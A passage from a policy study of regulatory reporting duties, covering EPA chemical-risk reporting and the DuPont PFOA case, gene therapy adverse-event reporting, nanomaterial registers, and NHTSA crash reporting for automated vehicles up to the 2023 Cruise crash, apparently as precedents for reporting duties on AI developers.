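The toxicologist now has a personal duty to report, because EPA's 2003 guidance extends that duty to any employee who can understand what the information means. She can fulfil it by telling her employer, but only if the company has set up a procedure for such reports. Under that procedure, the company must tell her in writing whether it passed the information on and, if it did not, that she has a right to go to the EPA herself. The senior officials responsible for reporting remain personally liable either way.

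The company also "obtained" the information when she took the call. If the EPA's reading had applied to nuclear suppliers, Babcock & Wilcox would have been treated as knowing about the danger revealed at Davis-Besse as soon as its engineer Bert Dunn did.

Almost anything can count as information. *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act*, written for lawyers in 1994, mentions telephone calls, conference speeches and internal memos. If a toxicologist clearing out files finds a memo from before the Act that describes severe health effects, the company may have to report it. A single case of cancer in a worker is enough to require a report if the evidence strongly implicates one or a few chemicals.

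Firms must report evidence of risk even when it falls short of proof. They have to weigh how serious the effect is against how likely it is to occur, but for cancer, birth defects and other grave effects the EPA gives exposure very little weight. The paint company therefore can't withhold its findings on the ground that nobody has used the solvent. It also can't discount the tumours because they are benign, or weigh the solvent's economic benefits against the risk. By contrast, a firm that finds environmental contamination, such as a chemical in groundwater, must report it only if the chemical is known to cause serious harm and significant exposure has occurred or is likely.

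The 1978 guidance defined "immediately" as within 15 working days, and since 2003 the limit has been 30 calendar days. The paint company's 30 days start with the telephone call, not with the laboratory's final report. In an emergency such as a large spill, the company should telephone as soon as it knows. It need not report information already published in a scientific journal or an American newspaper, information it must send the EPA under another law, or a result that only confirms a well-established effect.

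### A duty triggered by knowledge

A duty triggered by knowledge can give a regulator warning years before anyone is hurt, which makes it a close precedent for requiring AI developers to report dangerous capabilities found in tests. But a breach is harder to detect than a failure to report a boiler explosion. Neighbours knew when a factory boiler exploded, so an owner who didn't notify the Board of Trade was likely to be caught. In the paint company's case, only the company and its laboratory know about the rats. The evidence is in the firm's own files, and the regulator usually learns of it only if an employee talks, a lawsuit forces the files open, or the firm is persuaded to search them.

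Reporting evidence of risk also calls for a different judgment from reporting accidents. Railway companies could dispute the cause of a derailment, but not that it had happened. A chemical firm has to decide whether a result "reasonably supports" a conclusion it would rather not reach, and the people deciding may sincerely believe that the result means little.

### The compliance audit of the 1990s

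By 1991 the EPA had concluded from enforcement cases that some firms were getting this judgment wrong. They were wrongly discounting alarming results after a "weight-of-the-evidence" assessment, which compared a positive study with everything else they knew about the chemical. Some firms replied that the EPA had changed its interpretation of the law, and that its penalties were so high that nobody dared to look through old files. The Act allowed a fine of up to $25,000 for each day of a violation, so a firm that reported a study one year late could in theory be fined more than $9 million.

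The agency denied changing its interpretation but offered a way out. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) invited firms to search their files on these terms:

- A firm paid $15,000 for each overdue study that involved effects in humans and $6,000 for any other.
- Its total penalty could not exceed $1 million.
- Payment settled all civil and administrative claims over the late reporting of those studies.
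- The firm gave up its right to a hearing.
- If the EPA later found a reportable study that the firm had left out, the ordinary penalties applied.

The original agreement also required firms to accept that each study they submitted was a violation. According to EPA (2015), a revised version let them neither admit nor deny this. The change mattered to firms that feared lawsuits, because an admission could have helped plaintiffs.

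The EPA's *Office of Pollution Prevention and Toxics Fiscal Year 1997 Annual Report* (1998) counts 10,522 submissions from the audit, compared with about 1,350 ordinary submissions between 1978 and 1992. The EPA settled with 123 companies, which submitted an average of about 86 studies each.

If every one of those studies was overdue, firms had reported only about 11% of what they should have. The true rate could be higher, because firms had good reason to submit doubtful cases. Each study they submitted cost a fixed sum, while one they wrongly held back could cost millions, and a firm with 167 animal studies had reached the cap and could add more for free. The true rate could also be lower, because the count leaves out every firm that did not take part. Even so, firms would be unlikely to have had 10,522 studies to submit if the reporting system had been working well.

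It is also hard to say how much of this was honest confusion. *A Practitioner's Guide* attributes the problem to a lack of common understanding between the EPA and industry. The guidance had been vague on some points, and the agency did not issue further advice on judging tests of acute poisoning until 1991. But the EPA had already told firms in its 1978 guidance not to wait for conclusive evidence, which makes confusion a weaker excuse for withholding a study that found tumours.

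Firms seem to have reported more afterwards. EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, a 2026 document on the cost of the reporting duty, gives a total of 25,222 initial notices up to December 2025. Excluding notices from the audit, the total averages about 90 a year up to 1992 and about 400 a year since. Fear of penalties may explain some of the increase. A 2006 European law that made firms carry out more tests may also explain some of it, since a study done for Europe can be reportable in America too.

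The audit did not cover every company. After the EPA charged Hewlett-Packard with other violations of the Act in 1998, the company agreed to audit its remaining sites, with its liability for that audit capped at $600,000. The company's audit produced nine section 8(e) reports. According to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*, each would have been a million-dollar case without the cap.

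EPA received so many studies that it built a screening system to sort them by urgency, and it was still working through the last of them in 1997, five years after the deadline. The first review of a notice is still only a quick evaluation, which does not consider other toxicity data on the chemical or how many people are exposed to it. The agency uses notices to set priorities, plan tests and issue warnings. It also says many firms told it they had changed labels or manufacturing methods, or stopped making a chemical, in response to the results they reported.

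### DuPont and PFOA

The best-known breach of section 8(e) concerns PFOA, also called C8, a very persistent chemical that DuPont bought from 3M and used to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia.

In 1981, 3M told DuPont about a study in which the fetuses of rats given PFOA appeared to have eye defects. DuPont moved women out of the Teflon area and tested the blood of workers who were pregnant or had recently given birth. It found that PFOA had passed from at least one mother to her baby in the womb. DuPont did not send the EPA these results.

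In 1984 the company tested tap water from communities around the plant, on both sides of the Ohio River, and found PFOA there too. By 1991 it had found PFOA in a local water supply at a level above its own drinking water guideline, and it did not report this either. In 1997 the EPA asked DuPont for toxicity information on PFOA in connection with a waste permit. The agency later alleged that DuPont left the blood results out of its reply.

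The EPA found out through a farmer's lawsuit. Wilbur Tennant, whose land adjoined a DuPont landfill, sued the company in 1999 because he believed that something in a creek was killing his cattle. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained DuPont's internal documents through the lawsuit and sent many of them to the EPA in March 2001, almost twenty years after the blood tests.

In July 2004 the EPA filed a complaint over the blood results, the water tests and the incomplete reply of 1997. In December it filed another, over newer blood tests of people who lived near the plant. The parties settled a year later. *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont's Alleged Failure* (Nakayama, 2005) presented the terms to the board that had to approve them. Without admitting liability, DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million in penalties and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The EPA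 said this was the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under a federal environmental law.

Under the audit's terms, DuPont could have handed over the 1981 blood results for a penalty of at most $15,000. The water tests fell under a planned second phase, which was to cover data on contamination. After firms objected that they couldn't tell which findings were reportable, the EPA suspended that part of its guidance in June 1991. It cancelled the second phase in 1996 and did not finish the new guidance until 2003. The legal duty to report remained in force throughout, but for twelve years the agency offered firms little settled advice on findings like DuPont's in local drinking water.

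Scientists appointed under a settlement with local residents later studied the health of tens of thousands of people who had drunk the water. In 2011 and 2012 they reported probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney cancer, testicular cancer and thyroid disease. They found no probable link with birth defects, the fear that had led DuPont to test its workers' blood. Even so, if DuPont had reported the blood results in 1981, the EPA would have learned then that the chemical accumulated in people and reached the fetus, which could have prompted the research thirty years earlier.

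### Does the duty reward ignorance?

Wagner's worry about firms that prefer not to know the risks of their products applies to section 8(e), because a firm that never tests its solvent on rats has no results to report.

The pattern of reporting fits this worry. Only about 35 firms a year now submit section 8(e) notices. EPA says that nearly all are large or medium-sized, mainly because larger firms can afford the toxicity tests that produce most reports. A firm must notify EPA before selling a new chemical, but the original Act did not require it to test the chemical first. GAO (2005), a report by Congress's auditors, found that companies generally did not test voluntarily. EPA (2010), a report by the agency's inspector general, noted that most notices of new chemicals contained no data on toxicity or on what happens to the chemical in the environment. EDF, a campaign group, put the share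 with no test data at all at 67% and the share with no health data at 85%.

None of this proves that section 8(e) discouraged testing. Tests are expensive, so firms might have skipped them anyway. The audit is some evidence to the contrary, because it showed that 123 companies had kept accumulating thousands of studies while the duty was in force. They needed the results to protect workers, to satisfy customers or other regulators, and to defend themselves in court. So the duty doesn't stop firms from testing, though it may well deter some tests, most likely where a firm already suspects a bad result and nobody else is asking for the data.

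The usual reply is that a regulator with a reporting law also needs the power to order tests. Congress gave the EPA that power in Section 4 of the 1976 Act, but the agency could use it only by making a formal rule. It also first had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that firms produced it in large quantities with substantial releases or exposure. In many cases the EPA needed data about a chemical to make the finding that would let it require tests.

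The EPA made slow progress on testing. Almost four years after the Act passed, according to GAO (1980), no chemicals had been tested, and the agency lacked basic data on most of the 55,000 in use. GAO (1984) found that the EPA had chosen 22 chemicals for testing but had not finished the rules requiring firms to test them. In 1996 the agency proposed a test rule for 21 air pollutants. It then extended the comment period five times and still had no final rule by 2000.

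In 2016 Congress amended the Act to let the EPA require tests by order, which is much quicker than making a rule. The agency must also decide whether each new chemical is safe before it goes on sale, and it can demand tests if it lacks the information to decide. It has since issued test orders for PFAS, the family of chemicals that includes PFOA. It must justify each order, and in 2024 a federal appeals court threw out one that required tests on birds because the EPA had not adequately supported the need for them. For some substances, including nanomaterials in 2017, the agency has also used another part of section 8 to demand information that firms already hold.

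The European Union put the burden of providing safety data on firms. Under REACH, its 2006 chemicals law, a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it and submit safety data, with more data required at higher tonnages. Under the article titled "No data, no market", a firm may not sell the substance without the data, so it can't gain by staying ignorant of the risks.

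However, someone has to check what firms submit. German government scientists found that many registrations for high-volume chemicals lacked required data, and in 2020 the EU raised the minimum share of registrations that its chemicals agency must check from 5% to 20%. A fixed list of tests also detects only the hazards it was designed to detect. Europe therefore still needs firms to report unexpected findings, and REACH requires them to update their registrations when they learn of new risks.

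### Reporting to the public

In December 1984 a leak of toxic gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The following August, a leak from another Union Carbide plant, in West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital. In 1986 Congress passed a law to help communities prepare for such accidents and find out what local factories released.

That law created the Toxics Release Inventory. Factories above a certain size that use listed chemicals must report every year how much of each they released to air, water and land, whether routinely or by accident. A 1990 law also required information about waste and efforts to reduce it (EPA, 2022). The EPA publishes the figures by factory and by chemical, so anyone can compare one factory's releases with another's. Many section 8(e) notices are also public, but readers need some knowledge of toxicology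 to understand them.

The economist James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that publication of the first figures in 1989 cost companies in the inventory an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value that day. In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. According to the EPA, releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list throughout fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999.

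Economists disagree about how much of that fall was real and how much the inventory caused. Factories estimate most of their own releases, and Scott de Marchi and Hamilton reported in 2006 that large drops in reported emissions did not always match readings from air monitors. A factory that uses slightly less of a chemical can also fall below the reporting threshold and drop out of the figures while still polluting. Lori Bennear calculated in 2008 that this could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Stricter air-pollution laws may also have contributed to the fall, as may the EPA's 33/50 programme, in which companies volunteered to cut releases of selected chemicals. Both were introduced over the same period. The share-price evidence is the hardest to attribute to other causes, since only the publication was new that day, but it does not measure pollution.

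Industry has mostly fought over the size of the inventory. After the EPA nearly doubled the list of chemicals in 1994, the Chemical Manufacturers Association sued and lost (EPA, *Right-to-Know Program Upheld in Major Court Decision*, 1996). In 2006 the agency relaxed the rules so that more factories could file a short form without detailed figures, but Congress reversed the change in 2009.

The inventory also covers only listed chemicals, and somebody must suspect a chemical is harmful before it is listed. PFOA was not on the list when DuPont was testing the tap water around Parkersburg. Congress added it and more than 150 related chemicals with effect from 2020.

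## Gene therapy trials and nanomaterials: ignored duties and voluntary schemes, 1999 to 2017

Gene therapy reached patients in the 1990s and nanomaterials reached shops in the following decade, before scientists could say which harms to look for. A fixed list like the Toxics Release Inventory's was therefore little use for either. American health officials required gene therapy researchers to report every serious event but did not check that the reports arrived. Governments at first asked nanomaterials firms to volunteer what they knew and later required them to report, which allows a rough comparison of voluntary and mandatory reporting.

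### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy aims to treat a disease by delivering a gene to the patient's cells, often inside a modified virus. Jesse Gelsinger, 18, had a partial deficiency of a liver enzyme that the body needs to dispose of ammonia, which he controlled with drugs and a strict diet. In September 1999, researchers gave him the gene for the enzyme in a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania for which he had volunteered. They delivered it in an adenovirus, a type of virus that can cause colds. He died of multiple organ failure four days later, according to The Scientist's *Gene Therapy's Fall and Rise (Again)*.

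Unlike many deaths in such trials, Gelsinger's was hard to blame on his illness. *Assessment of Adenoviral Vector Safety and Toxicity* (2002), a report by a National Institutes of Health (NIH) advisory committee, notes that he was not close to death when he enrolled and that his illness was unlikely to have caused his death.

There had been warnings during the trial. Relias Media's *NIH* recounts that by December the Associated Press was reporting that an FDA investigation had found the researchers did not promptly report problems with the study. The Justice Department later alleged that earlier participants had suffered toxic reactions serious enough to stop the trial, and that the researchers had misrepresented their findings to the authorities. In 2005 the university and a Washington children's hospital that had taken part together paid just over $1 million to settle the case, without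 admitting wrongdoing.

### 39 reports out of 691

Gene therapy researchers answered to two federal agencies. The FDA decided whether a trial could go ahead, while the NIH funded much of the research and set safety rules for the institutions that took its money. After Gelsinger's death, the NIH pressed researchers who used adenoviruses to report all serious adverse events in their trials. According to California Healthline's *Gene Therapy*, the NIH had never seen 652 of the 691 reports they sent in. Researchers had submitted only the other 39, or 5.6%, as the NIH's rules required.

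That is close to the median of 6% for adverse drug reactions in ordinary medicine, even though gene therapy researchers had a duty to report. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the NIH wanted reports of every serious event, including those caused by a patient's disease, so the 652 missing reports don't mean that gene therapy had injured 652 people. But many of the late reports did not explain why a patient had died, so Gelsinger may not have been the first person killed by gene therapy.

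One reason for the silence was that the agencies had different reporting triggers. The FDA required prompt reports only of serious events that were unexpected and associated with the treatment, while the NIH required immediate reports of all serious events, whatever their cause. A researcher who concluded that a patient had died of cancer could therefore comply with the FDA's rule but break the NIH's by sending no urgent report. The cause was also often a matter of opinion. When fluid built up in the abdomen of a patient who had received a gene treatment from the company Vical, the investigator thought the treatment was possibly to blame, while Vical blamed the underlying disease.

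Researchers also had a reason to prefer reporting to the FDA, which kept companies' reports confidential, while the NIH's advisory committee discussed trials in public. A company that hoped to sell a treatment would be unlikely to want rivals and investors to read about its patients' deaths. According to an official notice quoted by Relias Media, some investigators and sponsors had begun to label their trial plans or adverse events confidential, which prevented the committee from reviewing them.

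Nobody seems to have noticed how few reports were arriving. By February 2000, according to a textbook chapter by Steinbrook, more than 4,000 patients had taken part in gene transfer studies, and 89% of the 372 trials registered with the NIH were early studies of safety and toxicity. So many participants were gravely ill that the NIH should have expected hundreds of serious events even if the treatments were harmless. The small number of reports should have warned it that events were going unreported. The NIH could also have checked its records against the FDA's, but its outgoing director, Harold Varmus, did not announce a comparison until December 1999, in a letter to a senator described in Pink Sheet's *NIH-FDA Gene Therapy Trial Adverse Event Reporting Study Under Way*.

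### One rule for both agencies

The NIH first proposed to enforce its broad rule more firmly. Under the proposal, according to Relias Media, researchers would report all adverse events immediately to an NIH office, which would tell the public committee without delay. Universities tried to make reporting easier. The University of Virginia's *Serious Adverse Event Reporting Form* (2001) was used for reports to the FDA, the NIH and two of the university's committees. It covered any serious event, "expected or unexpected", whether or not it was related to the treatment.

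In November 2001, however, the NIH adopted the FDA's narrower criteria for urgent reports, along with its deadlines of seven and 15 days. Researchers could report other events annually. The NIH also no longer let researchers withhold safety reports from the committee by calling them confidential.

The change left researchers with one rule to learn and no excuse for telling only one agency. But urgent reports again depended on the researcher's opinion about the cause, and the researcher might prefer to blame the disease rather than the treatment. Researchers did send reports, even of minor events. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee's *Serious and Other Selected Adverse Events Reported for Human Gene Transfer Protocols* (2007) lists a blood clot that caused no symptoms, which doctors found on a scan about a month after a cancer patient's last dose. In 2019 the NIH ended its separate reporting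 requirement and left the task to the FDA.

### Why nanomaterials escaped notice

A nanomaterial is usually defined as a material made of particles between 1 and 100 nanometres across in at least one dimension. A human hair is roughly 80,000 nanometres thick. In particles this small, a familiar substance can react differently or enter parts of the body that larger grains can't reach. Carbon nanotubes worried toxicologists because they are long and thin like asbestos fibres (Ryan, Takatori and colleagues, *Toward Safe and Sustainable Nanomaterials*, 2011).

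Under existing law, regulators did not learn who was making these materials. Companies in the United States had to give notice of new chemicals, but the EPA confirmed in January 2008 that a nanoscale form of a listed chemical was not new if its molecules were the same. A company could therefore start selling nanoscale titanium dioxide without giving notice. Section 8(e) still applied, but companies seldom had much evidence to report.

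### Britain asks for volunteers

Britain's environment department, Defra, ran a Voluntary Reporting Scheme for two years from September 2006. It invited companies and researchers to report what they knew about the physical and toxic properties of their nanomaterials. Defra (2009) explains that officials had too little evidence to judge the risks or tell whether existing controls covered them. Officials had sent the plan to more than 120 interested parties and received 37 replies. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering supported the scheme provided it did not delay research into health and environmental effects.

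The minister responsible, Lord Rooker, said it was critical that as many organisations as possible took part, according to Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*. Bergeson (2007), in *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme*, counted only six submissions by April 2007, though Defra believed more were coming. Three more arrived, and that summer an advisory committee recommended that Defra improve its guidance so that more firms would take part and send better data. The total was still nine the following May, according to Bergeson (2008) in *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*, and Defra was paying for a telephone survey to find out more about the companies. The final count was 11, nine from industry and two from universities.

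### The American stewardship programme

The EPA launched its own voluntary scheme, the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, in January 2008. In the basic part, firms sent the agency existing information about their materials, including hazards, exposure, uses and precautions. In the in-depth part, they would pay for new tests under a plan agreed with the agency. Officials wrote to, telephoned or met more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and promoted the programme at more than 30 meetings.

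By the July deadline, 16 companies and associations had reported on 91 materials. By 8 December, 29 had reported on 123, according to the EPA's interim report, *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2009). Most submissions described the material and its use, but very few included studies of toxicity or of what happens to the material in the environment. Only four companies had signed up for the in-depth part. The EPA concluded that most companies were not inclined to test their nanomaterials voluntarily.

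The EPA estimated what was missing by comparing the submissions with a commercial catalogue of nanomaterials and an inventory of consumer products. It identified 91 existing chemicals that firms probably sold in nanoscale form. Participants had reported on 28 of them, but for 13 of these they had described only research. One chemical can come in many nanoscale forms, with different particle sizes or crystal structures. Counting each form separately, the agency estimated that firms had left out about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale.

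That estimate is rough. The catalogue listed foreign suppliers and some products that firms may have made only to order, so the estimate may overstate the gap. But the consumer inventory missed products whose makers didn't advertise the nanomaterials in them. The EPA also couldn't tell whether each participant had reported everything it made, and counting participants wouldn't reveal that kind of under-reporting.

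The EPA still called the programme successful, because in less than a year it had learned about materials and safety practices that it would not otherwise have known about. The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data* (2009) argued from the same figures that it had failed. Both views have merit, because the EPA learned a good deal about the firms that came forward but almost nothing about the toxicity of what they made.

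Volunteering also carried a legal risk. The EPA thought that 18 of the materials might be new chemicals that needed a notice before commercial production, though some were only at the research stage. Technology Law Source's *Lukewarm Response to EPA's Nanoscale Material Stewardship Program* (2009) remarked that several companies should be relieved by the interim report's disclaimer that its findings were not official policy. But the EPA also wrote that the programme had helped it find and pursue several companies that needed to file notices for carbon nanotubes and similar materials. A careful lawyer could reasonably have advised a firm not to take part. The FAA's waiver reduces a similar risk for pilots who report their own mistakes.

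### California sends 26 letters

California's Department of Toxic Substances Control used a 2006 state law that let it demand information about a chemical from its makers and importers. On 22 January 2009 it wrote to 26 organisations that it believed made carbon nanotubes in the state or imported them, and gave them a year to answer six questions:

1. Where do your nanotubes go, in what quantities, and who are your main customers?
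2. How do you detect and measure them in the workplace and the environment?
3. What do you know about their presence in the environment, now and in future?
4. What do you know about their safety for workers, the public and the environment?
5. How do you protect your workers?
6. Are they hazardous waste when discarded, and how do you handle the waste?

The duty applied to any quantity, so it covered university laboratories as well as factories. Three days after the deadline, the department published the answers it had received and the names of companies that had not replied. It sent those companies a reminder in February.

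Nearly everyone eventually answered. Ryan and colleagues, who worked for the department, count 23 responses. DTSC's *Nanomaterials Information Call-In* (2010), the department's web page as of that June, lists 22 and accounts for the other four: three had gone out of business, and one claimed not to make nanotubes in California. Several of the 22 are dated after the deadline, so publishing the names may have helped.

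The answers were less useful than the response rate suggested. Technology Law Source's *Stanford University Responds to California's DTSC Data Call-In for Carbon Nanotubes* (2010) found little in Stanford's reply that the state didn't already know or couldn't have learned from a telephone call, and argued for a minimum quantity below which users wouldn't have to report. According to Legal Planet's *Calling All Nanotubes* (2009), the law also seems not to have let the department order health tests. An organisation that had never tested its nanotubes could truthfully answer the fourth question by saying it knew nothing.

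### France's annual declaration

Since 2013, France has required anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams a year of a substance in nanoparticle form to declare its identity, quantity and uses in a register. The requirement applies to substances intentionally made at the nanoscale, with at least half their particles measuring between 1 and 100 nanometres. According to *Éléments issus des déclarations des substances à l'état nanoparticulaire* (2026), the law behind the register aimed to learn which nanomaterials the country used, trace them from maker to last professional user, and gather knowledge for assessing risks and informing the public.

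The first round produced 3,409 declarations by June 2013, covering about 500,000 tonnes, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *1er recensement des nanoparticules*. About 670 of the more than 930 declarants were French. No other country had such complete information about its market.

The health and safety agency ANSES, which manages the register, examined 52,000 declarations from 2013 to 2017. It reported in *Nanomaterials* (2020) that 90% of the data describing the particles, such as their size and surface charge, were unusable, and that only 10% of the declarations gave correct information about use. ANSES blamed exemptions that officials had granted at the start to make the duty easier for firms to meet. It also wanted the data checked, and objected to secrecy rules that kept much of the information about the substances from the public.

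The data have since improved. ANSES's *Exploitation des données issues de la déclaration annuelle des substances* (2025) found that the declarations now identify substances in fine detail, but describe only patchily how firms use them, at which sites, and who is exposed. Firms need not declare what they know about hazards, though the authorities may separately request a fuller file on hazards and exposure. ANSES therefore recommended using the register to assess the risks of substances as well as trace them. After more than a decade of declarations, France can estimate how many tonnes of nanomaterials it uses, but the number of workers exposed to them is still unknown, according to Santé publique France's *Report on the EpiNano National Program*.

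### The American rule of 2017

The EPA eventually made reporting compulsory too. Its 2017 rule required firms to report once on nanomaterials they had made or processed in the previous three years, and to report new ones before making or processing them. Firms had to include any information they already held about health and environmental effects, but did not have to run new tests.

By May 2025 the EPA had received only 90 notifications, one of them in the previous year, according to OECD's *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials and Advanced Materials* (2026). The voluntary programme had covered 123 materials in less than 11 months. But the rule has large exemptions for materials that firms had already notified as new chemicals and for those without unique or novel properties, while the voluntary programme accepted many materials that existed only in laboratories.

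### Comparing the schemes

| Scheme | Duty | Who reports | Information requested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2006–2008 | Voluntary | Companies and researchers | Existing data on physical and toxic properties | 11 submissions |
| US stewardship programme, 2008–2009 | Voluntary | Makers, importers, processors, users and researchers | Existing data, with an option to fund new tests | 29 participants, 123 materials and 4 volunteers for testing by December 2008 |
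| California, 2009–2010 | Mandatory, once | 26 named organisations | Six questions about carbon nanotubes | 22 or 23 responses |
| France, from 2013 | Mandatory, every year | Makers, importers and distributors of 100 grams or more | Identity, quantity and uses | 3,409 declarations in the first round, more than 10,000 for 2022 |
| US rule, from 2017 | Mandatory, once per material | Makers and processors, with exemptions | Existing data, including any on hazards | 90 notifications by May 2025 |

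The closest comparison is between the American programme and California's, because officials in both approached firms directly. Even if all 29 American participants were among the companies and associations the EPA contacted, fewer than one in five of those contacted took part. In California, every organisation that was still in business and did not deny making nanotubes there replied. Britain and France also differed widely, with 11 British submissions in two years against about 670 French declarants in the first round.

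These gaps are too wide to be due to chance, and they are good evidence that an open invitation to report will miss most of an industry, which matters for the voluntary commitments AI developers have made. But we can't tell from the figures how much difference compulsion made by itself. California wrote only to organisations it had already identified, and half of the 22 on its list were universities or government laboratories, which had less to lose by answering. France counted distributors and very small quantities. British and American volunteers had to describe a material's toxicity, which takes more work than stating its tonnage, as French declarants did. Some firms might have volunteered if they had been asked for less information.

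Firms that join a voluntary scheme are also unlikely to be typical. Those with good safety practices have the most to gain from describing them, so a regulator that relies on volunteers may overestimate how careful the industry is.

Even the mandatory schemes told officials much more about who had nanomaterials than about whether those materials were dangerous, partly because they asked mainly about quantities and uses, and partly because nobody had done the tests. The EPA got further with its older system for approving new chemicals. It has reviewed almost 300 notices for nanomaterials since 2005. Because it had so little data on these materials, it has allowed firms to make many of them only under conditions, such as protective equipment for workers and a ban on releases into rivers and lakes. It has also ordered some tests.

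The European Union went furthest in asking for hazard data. From January 2020, its REACH law required specific information on the nanoscale forms of registered chemicals. By the first deadline, firms had made 86 submissions covering 34 substances, although estimates of the number on the market ranged from 200 to 2,000, according to a summary by the Nanotechnology Industries Association, a trade body. Of the submissions, 45% failed a completeness check. Industry complained that official guidance had appeared only in November. According to the OECD document, German authorities found five years later that some necessary test methods still did not exist or did not yet suit nanomaterials, and that the EU's chemicals agency had reviewed only a few of the registrations.

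## Automated vehicles: mandatory crash reports for an AI system, from 2021

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, began requiring companies to report crashes of vehicles that steer themselves. These vehicles use machine learning, software that learns from examples, to recognise pedestrians, lanes and traffic, which made this an early mandatory reporting scheme for an AI product. NHTSA also had a voluntary programme, AV TEST, in which companies shared information about their testing. But its sources of timely crash notifications before the new scheme were limited and generally inconsistent across manufacturers, according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

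NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01 under an existing statute that lets it require any person to file reports "by general or special order", so Congress did not have to pass a new law. NHTSA served the order on 108 companies, including carmakers, robotics firms and ride-hailing businesses, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). By May 2026 the list had 106 names. Car owners and companies not on the list have no duty to report.

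### Which crashes count

The order covers two kinds of technology. A driver-assistance system at Level 2 of the industry's scale, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. An automated driving system, at Levels 3 to 5, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. Waymo's robotaxis, at Level 4, can carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat.

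The table gives the deadlines in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current text.

| Result of the crash | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving (Levels 3–5) |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five days | Five days |
| A tow truck removes any of the vehicles | No report | Five days |
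| Other property damage above $1,000 | No report | 15th of the following month |
| Lesser damage, if the automated vehicle crashed alone or struck something | No report | 15th of the following month |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company receives notice of the crash, which can come from the car's own data, a customer, a lawsuit or a news story. The company has to report even if it hasn't verified the facts, so an allegation that an airbag went off is enough. A chemical firm, by contrast, has to weigh the evidence first. NHTSA chose broad, objective definitions to limit judgement calls. A vehicle counts as involved in a crash even if it doesn't touch anything, for example if it brakes abruptly and the car behind swerves into a lamppost.

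For driver-assistance systems, the reporting duty applies if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The system may be off at impact because the driver grabbed the wheel or the system handed back control just before. If the order covered only systems that were on at the moment of the crash, manufacturers could leave out many of the crashes that matter most. An attempt to switch the system on also counts, even if it did not turn on.

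NHTSA defends the 30-second window in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) as allowing for the handover of control and for drivers who are confused about whether the system is on. The rule also covers crashes the system had nothing to do with, such as one where the driver took control 25 seconds beforehand and then ran a red light. This creates some extra paperwork, but a narrower rule could let the manufacturer decide whether its own system was to blame.

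A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### What the amendments changed

NHTSA has amended the order three times. Under the original version, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to update the report on the tenth day, according to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021). NHTSA (2021) explained that the first report allowed an immediate follow-up and the second gave the company time to gather details. An amendment in August 2021 made no substantive changes.

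By December 2021 the agency had decided that one report within five days was enough for crashes that met the criteria only because a vehicle was towed or an airbag deployed. Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, describe the five-day deadline for less serious crashes as one of the main changes in the second amendment, which took effect in May 2023.

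The third amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, went further by abolishing the one-day report, so a company now has five days to report even a fatal crash. It dropped tow-aways as a trigger for reporting crashes involving driver-assistance systems. It also introduced the $1,000 threshold, which excluded many minor crashes in which another driver hit a stationary robotaxi. Two companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they have different information, and companies with nothing to report no longer have to file a monthly form.

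NHTSA's reason was that, after thousands of reports, it had found that reports of minor collisions were less likely to lead to useful action. It estimates that the scheme now takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected to the exemptions and to the lack of any serious attempt to deal with under-reporting.

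In May 2026, after public comment, NHTSA kept the order unchanged and said it planned to turn it into a permanent regulation. It rejected proposals to collect mileage, verify reports independently and include near misses, mainly because they would create extra work for companies. The decision on near misses is debatable, because automated vehicles carry cameras and sensors that can record them. A regulator would not have to rely on people's willingness to report their own mistakes, the way NASA relies on pilots.

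### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The dragging probably injured her further, according to *Rise of the machines*, a study of driverless-car crashes (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026).

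By the next morning, many people at Cruise knew about the dragging. That day the company met with NHTSA and with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued its permits. Cruise showed video from the car, but its staff did not point out that the car had moved again after stopping. The DMV later said the video it saw had ended at the first stop, while Cruise maintained that it had played the whole recording. Lawyers hired by Cruise to investigate concluded that the company had tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing it clearly. They also found that employees had relied on the video to reveal the dragging instead of mentioning it.

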